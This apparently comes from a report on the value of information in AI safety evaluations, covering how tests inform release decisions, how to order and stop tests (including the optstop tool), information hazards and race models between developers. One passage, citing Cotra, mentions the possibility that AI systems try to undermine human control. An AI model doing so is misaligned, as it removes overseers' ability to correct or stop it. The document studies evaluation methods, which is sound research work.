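Under other proposals, evaluators would connect their work to decisions but would not have to calculate its value. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state the concrete decisions that the results will inform and the outcomes that would trigger specific actions, such as cancelling a launch or redesigning the model. If evaluators wrote this down before testing, readers could see whether any result was likely to affect a decision, but they would also need probabilities and payoffs to judge whether the evaluation was worth its cost.

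*From More to Better* (2026) also recommends that every evaluation have a clear role in decisions, partly because each new one makes the whole set harder to interpret. That role doesn't have to be deciding a launch. A test of how well an AI agent fixes software errors may only help its developers improve it, while a rare but very damaging failure might be enough to block a launch even if average quality has improved.

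*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) focuses on organisations that buy AI systems. It proposes interviewing the people affected and turning their concerns into things an evaluator can measure. In its example, a railway operator is considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, and whether it shifts legal responsibility onto frontline workers. The evaluators then write a brief that lists the decisions to be made, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed. These steps cover much of the early part of the valuation procedure, but the paper doesn't list payoffs or probabilities among the brief's contents.

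*Reliability of AI Agents* comes closer to a calculation by addressing how much an evaluation programme would have to be worth to cover its cost. This break-even figure is useful when the benefits are hard to estimate, because a manager may still be able to judge whether they exceed it.

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed the institute's priorities: misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on society; AI systems that act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. The institute had chosen these areas by looking for the greatest potential harm, for subjects where government had special expertise, and for work that others were not already doing. Its priorities have changed with the technology. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices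 for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models.

This is an informal way of estimating value. Avoiding duplicated work makes sense because a test that repeats a known result can't change much, but potential harm is an incomplete guide. If a risk is so serious that developers already apply every safeguard they have, a test that confirms it may change nothing, while a test of a smaller risk could settle an open decision. The institute partly addresses this by planning to define in advance which results would cross a capability threshold and should trigger action. Its method would be much closer to a value of information analysis if the institute also estimated the chance that a result would change what a developer does.

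### What a single decision leaves out

People who run evaluations could object that this procedure undervalues their work, because an evaluation can be useful without changing one company's decision about one model. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations also improve the basic science of AI, help society prepare for its effects, and give governments shared evidence for discussing policy. The AI Security Institute says that independent tests let outsiders check companies' claims. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's public summary of two years of tests as a way to cut through hype and misinformation.

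Cotra, who has worked on investigations by METR, makes a stronger version of the objection. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks the most urgent need is to produce and publish much more evidence, so that companies and outside scientists can develop shared standards. Someone who accepts this would say that nobody can estimate the probabilities the procedure requires until that research is done.

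An analyst can answer much of the scientific objection by including later decisions in the analysis. Suppose the developer expects ten more similar releases and will run the human trial each time, for a net gain of 8 per release. Researchers propose a study to check whether a new question set is as accurate as the trial. The set has a 30% chance of being as accurate and is otherwise useless. If the study confirms its accuracy, the developer can get the same information for 0.5 instead of 10, which saves 9.5 per release. The study can't affect the present release, but its expected value over the next ten is 10 × 0.3 × 9.5 = 28.5. The institute calls it an open scientific question how far automated tests that take days can replace expert work and human trials that take weeks.

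The analysis can include other people's decisions in the same way. At a prior of 20%, the red team is worth nothing to a developer that can't fix what the team finds. But suppose three other developers each have a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and could copy the red team's methods if they knew them. Each would gain 8 and pay 2, for a total net gain of 18. Cotra warns that the reports companies now publish usually lack the detail competitors would need to copy a method. If only one of the three could copy the methods, the net gain would be 6. The developer that pays for the red team receives none of this gain, so it may need outside funding or a legal duty to publish.

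Trust is harder to include, because an evaluation can improve behaviour before it produces any result. Srivastava gives a formula for deterring fraud that also applies to a company tempted to make a false safety claim. Let G be what the company gains if nobody exposes the claim, C what it loses if somebody does, and T what it gains by being honest. A false claim has an expected payoff of (1 − p)G − pC, where p is the chance of exposure, so honesty pays better if

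p > (G − T) / (G + C)

If G is 2, C is 3 and T is 0.3, an outside test with more than a 34% chance of exposing a false claim is enough to deter the company from making it. The company then tells the truth, the test finds nothing wrong, and nobody changes a decision because of the result. The test's EVSI could therefore be zero even though it prevented a false claim. An analyst has to estimate this benefit separately, by asking how the company would behave if it did not expect a test.

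Including later decisions also makes it easier to justify almost any evaluation, because someone can always imagine another decision that it might inform. Each later decision should therefore meet the same standard as the first, with a named decision-maker, a date and a result that would change the action. The study of the new question set is worth 2.85 for each later release. If it cost 20, its value would exceed its cost only after at least eight releases, and the questions might become too easy for newer models before then.

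## In what order should tests be run, and when should they stop?

A developer that needs several studies can often see one result before paying for the next. In the release example with two causes, the AI model is dangerous only if it has a dangerous capability (probability 0.4) and the standard safeguards fail (probability 0.5). Suppose one study would show with certainty whether the model has the capability, another would show with certainty whether the safeguards fail, and each costs 5.

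| Plan | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the capability only | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Study the safeguards only | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Run both studies at once | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| Capability first, then safeguards if the capability is present | 32 | 7 | 25 |
| Safeguards first, then capability if the safeguards fail | 32 | 7.5 | 24.5 |

The last two plans gain as much as running both studies at once, because a model without the capability is safe whatever the safeguards do. They cost less because the developer sometimes skips the second study. Starting with the capability study is slightly better because it has a 60% chance of making the other study unnecessary, compared with 50% for the safeguards study. If the costs differ, the developer should divide each study's cost by its chance of making the other unnecessary, and start with the study that has the lower result.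 For example, if the safeguards study costs 5, the capability study should come first only if it costs less than 6.

Running studies one after the other takes longer than running them at once. Suppose again that the model will be current for a year and that its payoffs build up evenly. If each study takes a month, studying the capability first is worth 21.7 and running both at once is worth 19.3. If each takes more than four and a half months, the second result comes too late to be worth its cost, so the developer should study only the capability. Running both at once is best when studies are slow but cost little. If each study costs 1, running both at once beats the other plans when each takes between about four weeks and ten months.

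With two studies, the developer can compare every plan. With ten studies that each have two possible results, each study may have given either result or not been run, so there are 59,049 states of knowledge to plan for. With thirty such studies, there are about 200 trillion. Most of the methods in this section help the developer choose well without working through every state.

### Substitutes and complements

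In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call pieces of information substitutes if having one makes the others less valuable, and complements if it makes them more valuable. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close and neither figure alone shows whether they are.

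The same two studies, with the same payoffs, can be substitutes or complements depending on the probabilities. With the probabilities above, learning about the safeguards is worth 20 on its own but only 8 to a developer who has already studied the capability, so the studies are substitutes. In the earlier case, where the capability and the safeguard failure each had a probability of 0.09, each answer was worth nothing alone but the two together were worth 2.9, so the studies were complements. Chen and Waggoner found that, apart from trivial cases, there are generally no pieces of information that are substitutes in every decision.

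Choosing studies by ranking their separate values can produce a poor set. Suppose the developer has time for two studies and three teams are available. Two of the teams would each settle the capability question, and the third would settle the safeguards question. Their studies are separately worth 24, 24 and 20, so a developer who goes by the ranking would choose both capability teams. Those two studies are worth only 24 together, because the second repeats the first. One capability study and the safeguards study would have been worth 32.

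### Choosing a set one study at a time

Greedy selection avoids this mistake. The developer picks the most valuable study, recalculates what each of the others would add to it, picks the one that adds the most, and continues until time or money runs out. Once it has hired the first capability team, the second would add nothing and the safeguards team would add 8, so the developer hires the safeguards team.

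If returns always diminish as the developer adds studies, greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. Adding all k studies from the best set would close the gap between the current set and the best one, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is 25% for two studies and never more than 37%. Chen and Waggoner show that efficient methods with the 63% guarantee also exist for a fixed budget when studies have different prices, although picking the most valuable affordable study each time does not provide it.

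The guarantee doesn't hold when studies are complements. The case with two probabilities of 0.09 shows this if we add a third study, on an unrelated question, that is worth 0.5 whatever else the developer learns. If the developer can run only two studies, greedy selection picks the third study first, and then neither of the others adds anything. The total value is 0.5, while the other two studies together are worth 2.9. Chen and Waggoner prove that no method can guarantee even a small fraction of the best value in such cases, unless the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of studies.

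Methods for choosing tests have stronger guarantees for reducing uncertainty than for improving decisions. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) describes a method that selects a nearly optimal set of observations under weak assumptions, but it measures value by the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is. As the example of the two teams of investigators showed, the evidence that most changes a developer's beliefs can have no value for its decision. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) notes that several earlier greedy methods apply to a much wider range of models but have no guarantees.

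Greedy selection can also use results as they arrive. Golovin and Krause (2010) prove in *Adaptive Submodularity* that an adaptive version is competitive with the best possible plan if the expected benefit of each new observation shrinks as earlier results come in. A developer choosing among only a few studies doesn't need this condition. Ten studies form 1,024 possible sets, and a computer can value each one if the decision model is fast. With more studies, the developer can at least check every pair for complements before relying on a greedy choice.

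### Searching for one option to adopt

Sometimes a developer has to choose one of several candidates, such as safeguards, and can pay to test how good each one is. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem known as Pandora's box. Each box contains a prize of unknown value and costs money to open. The searcher can open as many boxes as they like but keeps only one prize.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, r, defined by

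E[max(v − r, 0)] = c

where v is the value of the prize and c is the cost of opening the box. If the searcher already had a prize worth r, the expected improvement from opening the box would exactly equal its cost. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value, and stop when the best prize found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example that we can apply to safeguards. A developer already has a tested safeguard worth 10, and testing either of two others costs 1.

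| Candidate | Possible value | Gain from testing it and then stopping | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| B | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 13 |

The developer should test A if it can run only one more test, but it should start with B if it can test the other candidate when the first disappoints. Testing B first then gives an expected payoff of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for testing A first. A success with B would end the search because its payoff is larger, and the developer can still fall back on A if B fails. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that in other cases the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

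The rule is optimal only if the candidates' values are independent, the searcher knows the odds, and no prize can be taken without opening its box. The release decision doesn't meet the last condition, because the developer can open or restrict the model without testing it. It would also fail the independence condition if the safeguards shared a weakness, since a bad result for one would then make bad results for the others more likely.

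Pandora's box is a special case of a problem that the statistician John Gittins solved in the 1970s. In the general version, the decision-maker learns about each project gradually and keeps choosing which one to work on next. The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, is one form of this problem. The problem was considered so hard that, in a story Scully and Terenin repeat, a well-known scholar said it was not the kind of problem that can be solved.

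A project's Gittins index is the fixed payment that would make the decision-maker indifferent between taking it now and continuing with the project while keeping the option to take it later. For example, suppose a third safeguard, C, has a 50% chance of passing a quick check that costs 1. If it passes, a full trial costing 2 would show whether it is worth 20 or nothing, which are equally likely. C's index starts at 12, rises to 16 if it passes the check, and falls to zero if it fails. B's index of 13 is the highest, so the developer should test B first. If B turned out to be worthless, A and C would be tied at 12.

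Always working on the project with the highest index is optimal if the projects are independent, only one can advance at a time, the others stay unchanged while they wait, and the work has no fixed deadline. Future payoffs may count for less than immediate ones. Research on AI often breaks these conditions because new models come out while a project waits, and one project's results may affect another. Scully and Terenin show that choosing by the index still performs well in several problems where it isn't optimal, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb for a funder with several long research programmes.

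### A limited number of measurements

The knowledge gradient is a rule for choosing what to measure next. It calculates the EVSI of each possible measurement, which is how much that measurement would increase the expected payoff of the final decision if no others followed, and picks the measurement with the highest EVSI. If measuring one option also provides information about similar options, the calculation includes that benefit.

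Frazier, Powell and Dayanik state in the online supplement to *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs* that the knowledge-gradient rule is optimal when only one measurement remains, and that its disadvantage compared with the best possible plan shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows. Neither property shows how well the rule performs with a budget of, say, twenty measurements.

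The rule can go badly wrong if a single measurement is never enough to change the decision. In the earlier example where the developer flags any model that succeeds at a task, a test with eight or fewer tasks was worth nothing, and one with sixteen was worth 15.5. A developer who considered tasks one at a time, and stopped when the next one had no value, would not run any. Calculating the value of whole batches of tasks avoids this problem.

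### Wald's sequential test

The same idea of stopping when the evidence is strong enough also applies within a single test. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for inspecting manufactured goods without fixing the number of items in advance. The inspector has two hypotheses and, after each item, multiplies together how much more likely each observation so far is under one hypothesis than under the other. The inspection stops when this product, the likelihood ratio, rises to

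(1 − β) / α

or falls to

β / (1 − α)

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β is the acceptable rate of missed dangers.

Suppose a dangerous AI model succeeds at 30% of tasks and a safe one succeeds at 10%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.78. To match the accuracy of the stronger release test, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, so the developer flags the model if the ratio reaches 8 and clears it if the ratio falls to 0.22. Succeeding at the first two tasks is enough to flag the model, and failing the first six is enough to clear it. The sequential test uses about 11 tasks on average, whether the model is safe or dangerous. A test with a fixed number of tasks needs 18 to be as accurate.

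If the tasks are independent and one of the two hypotheses is exactly true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer tasks on average than the sequential probability ratio test. But if a model succeeds at about 20% of tasks, which is between the two hypothesized rates, the likelihood ratio could stay between the stopping limits for a long time. A developer with a deadline therefore needs a maximum number of tasks and a rule for what to do if the test reaches it.

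Checking an ordinary significance test after every observation forfeits Wald's protection against false alarms. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking will eventually find a significant result even if there is nothing to find. *CELEUS* (2026) gives a similar warning about confidence intervals that evaluators update repeatedly and use to decide when to stop.

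Wald's method is also not designed for hypotheses that change with the data, as *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains. An auditor who notices mistakes on medical questions and then concentrates on medicine is changing the hypothesis in this way.

Several recent methods deal with both problems by treating a test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against a claim, such as "this AI system is reliable". If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can change the questions or stop at any time, and rejects the claim if the money reaches 20 units. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is the simplest example of such a running total.

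Zhou and colleagues use this method for audits in which people pick the next case after seeing earlier results. They simultaneously test the claim that the system meets a minimum standard for every sufficiently large group of cases and the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group for which it doesn't. In their experiments, auditors could sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. But rejecting the second claim shows only that the system passed this particular audit. As with a red team that finds nothing, the result shows that the system is reliable in general only if the auditor would have found a serious weakness had there been one.

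### Which method suits which constraint

| Constraint | Method | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, with many tests in parallel | Greedy selection of a set | Tests are worth much more together than separately |
| Fixed number of measurements | Knowledge gradient | One more measurement can't change the decision |
| A price for each candidate, with one to adopt | Weitzman's rule | Candidates are related, or can be adopted untested |
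| Several long projects and no deadline | Gittins index | Projects change while they wait |
| Two hypotheses and a price for each observation | Wald's test | Neither hypothesis is true, or they change |

A developer with a deadline can run a batch of tests in parallel and use the results to choose the next batch. This takes less time than running the tests one at a time, and it keeps some of the savings that sequential testing offers over running every test at once.

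### Adaptive tests of language models

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making tests of language models more efficient. It reports that for some widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions can give results close to those of the full set. One reason is that many questions test the same abilities, which makes them substitutes in the sense used above.

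Computerized adaptive testing, which examiners developed for people, selects questions to suit the test-taker. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical questions. The program asks a random first question, estimates the language model's ability from the answer, and then asks the question that would be most informative about a model of that ability. It updates the estimate after each answer and picks the next question the same way, until it meets a stopping rule, such as a limit of 50 or 500 questions.

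Adaptive testing requires a bank of questions whose difficulty the evaluators already know from testing other models. Ling and colleagues warn that old results may be a poor guide to a much more capable model, in which case a random sample of questions can do about as well. Adaptive testing also gives models different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare, and waiting for each answer can make the test slower. If two models are nearly equal, finding out which is better may take almost the full benchmark.

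### optstop

The AI Security Institute has released a free tool, optstop, that determines when to stop testing and doesn't require a bank of questions of known difficulty. The institute's *Optimal stopping* explains that some evaluations of advanced models now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), so unnecessary attempts are expensive.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool that calculates a credible interval for a model's score as results come in. This interval is a range that probably contains the true value. The tool stops testing when the interval is narrower than a target the evaluator chose, or when more data barely narrows it. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one question and to whole groups of questions.

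Deciding when to stop needs more caution when successes are rare. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 200 times in a row, and the interval would then be narrow and close to zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop collects more data by multiplying the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target.

Pilditch tried optstop on nine evaluations, covering three kinds of score (pass or fail, marks from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) at low, medium and high levels of performance. The pass-or-fail tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, and GPT-4o on graduate-level science and general knowledge. The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with limits on answer length to vary the quality. Each evaluation had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and the target was a 97% interval less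 than 5 percentage points wide. The evaluations ran in full while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the scores at that point with the final ones.

| Kind of score | Average share of attempts saved | Average change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 73% | 0.6 |
| Marks from 0 to 10 | 75% | 0.1 |
| Continuous | 95% | 1.1 |

Savings in individual evaluations ranged from 57% to 97% and averaged 81%. Scores changed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. The institute announced that the tool saved these attempts "without impacting score estimates", which is a little too strong. When Pilditch tested whether stopping early changed each score by less than 2 points, three of the nine comparisons were inconclusive, although the combined results showed almost no average effect.

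Part of the saving comes from the large number of attempts in the original plan. With the variances in the earlier example of repeated attempts, ten attempts at each of 200 questions give a standard error of 2.8 points, and one attempt at each gives 3.5. An evaluator could therefore have cut 90% of the attempts in advance and raised the standard error by only 0.7 points. Pilditch acknowledges that there is less to save in an evaluation with fewer questions or attempts.

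The intervals may also be less reliable than stated. In a simulation of pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. None of the nine evaluations triggered optstop's extra caution for rare successes, because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch did test that feature separately. These are good reasons to follow the institute's advice and compare optstop's early results with full runs before letting it stop an evaluation, especially one for rare but dangerous abilities.

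### Precise scores and good decisions

Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop when an estimate is precise from rules that stop when the evidence is strong enough to choose between hypotheses. optstop uses the first kind, which suits an evaluator who will publish a score for many people to use. A developer with one decision to make may need to stop much earlier or much later than this rule would.

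Suppose a developer will add a safeguard if a model succeeds at more than 30% of attempts at a dangerous task. After 50 independent attempts, the model has succeeded 40 times, and the 97% interval for its success rate runs from about 68% to 92%. Narrowing that interval to 5 points would take about 1,200 attempts in total, but the developer already knows enough to add the safeguard. If the model had succeeded at 31% of attempts, even an interval 5 points wide would include the 30% threshold.

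Even then, more testing may not be worthwhile. Near a decision threshold, the two actions often have almost equal expected payoffs, so choosing the wrong one loses little. In the release example, a developer who opens a model with an 11% chance of danger, just above the 10% threshold, has an expected payoff only 4 lower than if it restricted the model. Value of information analysis therefore gives a third rule, which is to stop when no further batch of tests, of any size, would raise the expected payoff by more than the batch costs.

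### When to delay the decision itself

A developer can also wait for evidence that will arrive without a study. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible choices, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that someone who compares only the current expected benefits will choose the irreversible option too readily, even if they don't mind taking risks. Waiting has additional value if new information may arrive before the next chance to choose.

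In the release example, suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 8%. Open release is worth 68 and restricting is worth 60, so the developer would open the model if it could decide only once. Suppose instead that each payoff is split evenly between the two halves of the year, and that the developer will learn at mid-year whether the model is dangerous. Opening the model is irreversible because people will copy it. If the developer restricts the model for six months and then chooses, its expected payoff is 30 + 0.92 × 50 + 0.08 × 30 = 78.4, which is 10.4 more than if it opens the model at once. With the option to wait, the developer should open the model immediately only if the chance of danger is below about 5.3%, rather than below 10%.

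If the developer could withdraw an open model and so avoid any harm in the second half of the year, opening it first would be worth 82.4, and waiting would be a mistake. The argument for delay therefore depends on whether opening the model is irreversible.

It also depends on information arriving while the developer waits. If nobody learns anything about the danger from a restricted model, waiting six months and then opening it is worth only 30 + 34 = 64, less than opening it at once. A small trial under realistic conditions could reveal whether the model is dangerous. If it does, and costs 5 more than ordinary restriction, its expected payoff is 73.4. Such a trial is better than immediate release at any extra cost below 10.4. This is similar to the medical case in which a health service can learn about rare side effects only by using a treatment widely, except that a dangerous AI model may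 do irreversible harm during the trial.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a related choice for companies that use AI. A company can deploy a system now, run a pilot, or wait for better technology. Deploying brings immediate benefits, but the company can't recover the installation cost, and the system will capture only part of later improvements. A pilot costs less than deploying, and the company learns how to use AI by running it. Waiting is free but doesn't give the company this experience.

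In this model, more uncertainty about future technology makes waiting and piloting more attractive, because the company can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. The added uncertainty doesn't change the value of deploying now. Faster expected progress can also favor waiting if a system installed today would soon be out of date. The table shows one of Tewari's illustrative cases, in which the average quality of AI is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8.

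| Share of later improvement that today's system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn, so the pilot builds skill but doesn't reveal whether the system is safe or useful. A pilot that also provided such evidence would be worth more. The model includes only a company's profits, and its numbers are not estimates from real companies. Tewari also works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Tewari's analysis supports the general case for keeping options open, but it can't show how long a developer should delay a dangerous AI model.

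### When waiting is costly

To account for competition, Tewari reduces the value of waiting or piloting by the amount a company loses by entering the market late. In the release example, a developer that would lose more than 10.4 to competitors during the six months should open the model at once, if it considers only its own payoffs. Some of that loss is a gain for its competitors, so it may not be a loss to society. If a rule made every developer wait for the same evidence, each would lose much less by waiting.

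Waiting for better evidence about the dangers of open models may itself be irreversible for a regulator, because developers may meanwhile release models that nobody can recall. Arrow and Fisher's argument would then support temporary restrictions, which the regulator can lift if the models prove safe. Restrictions can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a research group closes or a patient misses a treatment that a restricted model would have helped to find. The regulator has to compare the irreversible effects of each choice and how much it expects to learn under each.

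## Can gathering information do harm?

Waiting for evidence makes sense if the evidence will help. By Good's theorem, free information helps on average, but only if gathering it changes nothing else and the chooser understands the evidence and maximises expected utility. When one of these conditions fails, information can have negative value, meaning that people would do better without it even if it were free.

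### When early news prevents insurance

Information can do harm by changing what other people are willing to agree to. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that a community of risk-averse people might pay an expert to keep quiet.

Suppose two farmers each harvest 90 tonnes of grain in a good year and 10 in a bad one. One does well in wet years and the other in dry years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If neither knows what the weather will be, they can agree to split the grain equally, and each is sure of 50 tonnes. But if a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who expects a good year has no reason to share. So before the forecast, each farmer has an even chance of ending up with 90 tonnes or 10.

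If each farmer's utility is the square root of the amount of grain they get, that gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 40 tonnes, because [(√90 + √10) / 2]² = 40. So before the forecast, each farmer would give up as much as 10 tonnes to stop anyone from publishing it early.

The forecast might also help the farmers choose what to plant. If it raised every harvest by more than 25%, they would be better off with it, even without insurance. They could also sign their agreement before reading the forecast, so that they had insurance and could still use the forecast to choose what to plant. Hirshleifer notes both that gains in production can offset the lost insurance and that the harm depends on the news arriving before people trade. AI developers might lose insurance in the same way if tests showed whose models were dangerous before the developers had agreed to share the risk.

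Hirshleifer also explains why people may pay for information that is worth less to society than it costs. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and does $5 worth of good by identifying the fastest horse. An owner convinced that his horse will win might expect to make $90 from betting. Two such owners would gladly pay for the race together, although they can't both be right and one's winnings are the other's losses.

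### Races between developers

Information can also make competitors take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

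A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the enmity between teams. With n teams, the safety levels in equilibrium, none of which can exceed 1, are

- µ / (en) if no team knows any capability, including its own
- x / (en − e + 1) if each team knows only its own capability, x
- Δ / e for the leading team if everyone knows every capability, where Δ is its lead over the second team

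In the first case, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, where s is the safety level that all the teams choose. The team would win with probability 1/n even without the cut, and if it wins, the cut adds ε to the risk that its AI fails. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives the first formula.

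The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity | Highest capability, µ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows it is just behind will drop its precautions to get ahead, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if neither team knows anything and about 0.29 if both know everything. The information has negative value for both teams, even though both understand it correctly. In the last row, where enmity is lower and precautions matter more to who wins, it is safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves.

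*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a lead only makes winning more likely, and a parameter m sets by how much. In the paper's main example, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6. When m is 6 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below 6, luck matters more and public information is safer, because a rival that turns out to be far behind competes less and even close rivals gain little by cutting corners.

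Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own delayed satellite project. In the missile race, by contrast, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, since they give only one example of each situation. The missile case also involved Soviet boasting, so it may illustrate the effects of false information more than those of secrecy.

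A newer model gives a stronger argument for openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, the leading firm may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

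The models' results differ partly because information can be used differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's position only to judge whether cutting corners would benefit them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also react to a rival that speeds up. AI developers release new systems several times a year, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a final race to build one decisive system would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

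There is less evidence about what people actually do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies often cut planned safety evaluations short. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' behaviour depended on their position in the race, what their opponent did and how the first round went. If people who fall behind do become less careful, telling a developer that it is behind could be dangerous. But the experiment's findings came from exploratory analyses, and an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk.

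### Findings that other people can use

Armstrong and colleagues, including Nick Bostrom, call their result an example of an information hazard, a term from a 2011 paper by Bostrom. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that was already public but that few people had noticed. A report on a dangerous AI capability could create a data hazard through its test questions, an idea hazard through its main finding and an attention hazard through its publicity.

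In the release example, suppose a finding of danger causes a loss, D, to people other than the developer because it shows attackers what the model can do. Perfect information is worth 32 to the developer and has a 0.2 chance of revealing danger, so its net value to society is 32 − 0.2D, which is negative if D is greater than 160. The next table compares the other studies from earlier examples, assuming only a correct finding of danger causes the loss.

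| Study | Value for the decision | Chance of correctly finding danger | Net value is negative if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 32 | 0.2 | 160 |
| Stronger test | 14.4 | 0.16 | 90 |
| Team that looks for proof of danger | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Team that looks for proof of safety | 16 | 0 | Never |

The developer already planned to restrict the model, so a study is useful only if it shows that the model is safe. Evidence of danger wouldn't change the decision, and it is the only result that could do harm if leaked. The team that looks for proof of safety provides half the value of perfect information without producing a description of the danger. A developer worried about leaks should therefore consider what a study could reveal as well as how accurate it is.

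A developer that counts only its own payoffs would pay up to 32 for perfect information even if D were 1,000. The information would then have positive value for the developer but negative value for society.

### Does publishing capability results speed up AI development?

People who want to reduce AI risk disagree about whether to measure and publish what AI systems can do. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, an online discussion started by Charlie_Guthmann (2026), the arguments for benchmarks were that they improve forecasts, show which defences to build, warn people of danger and provide tools for checking that countries keep to a treaty. The main argument against benchmarks was that they speed up AI development.

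In reply, Michael Dickens suggested that published results attract investment by making progress more obvious, and that benchmarks help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. He also doubted that warnings work, because he thought people in power had ignored earlier ones. Another participant thought that only an obvious jump in capability or an accident that affected the public would cause alarm.

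Nobody in the discussion offered data on how much faster development becomes. Companies already measure their own models, so they may learn little from one more published score, but a new benchmark gives them a new target. OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, so the claim that results never change anything is too strong. But those were the company's own tests, so this doesn't show that public benchmarks have the same effect.

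The two sides would need to estimate how much publishing a benchmark speeds up dangerous AI, how much preparation time a strong government response would gain, and how likely publication is to cause that response. As a rough example, suppose that publication brings dangerous AI forward by one month and that the response would gain the equivalent of two years of preparation. If every month is equally valuable, publication is worthwhile when its chance of causing the response is above 1 in 24, or about 4%. If the response would gain only three months, the chance has to be above 33%.

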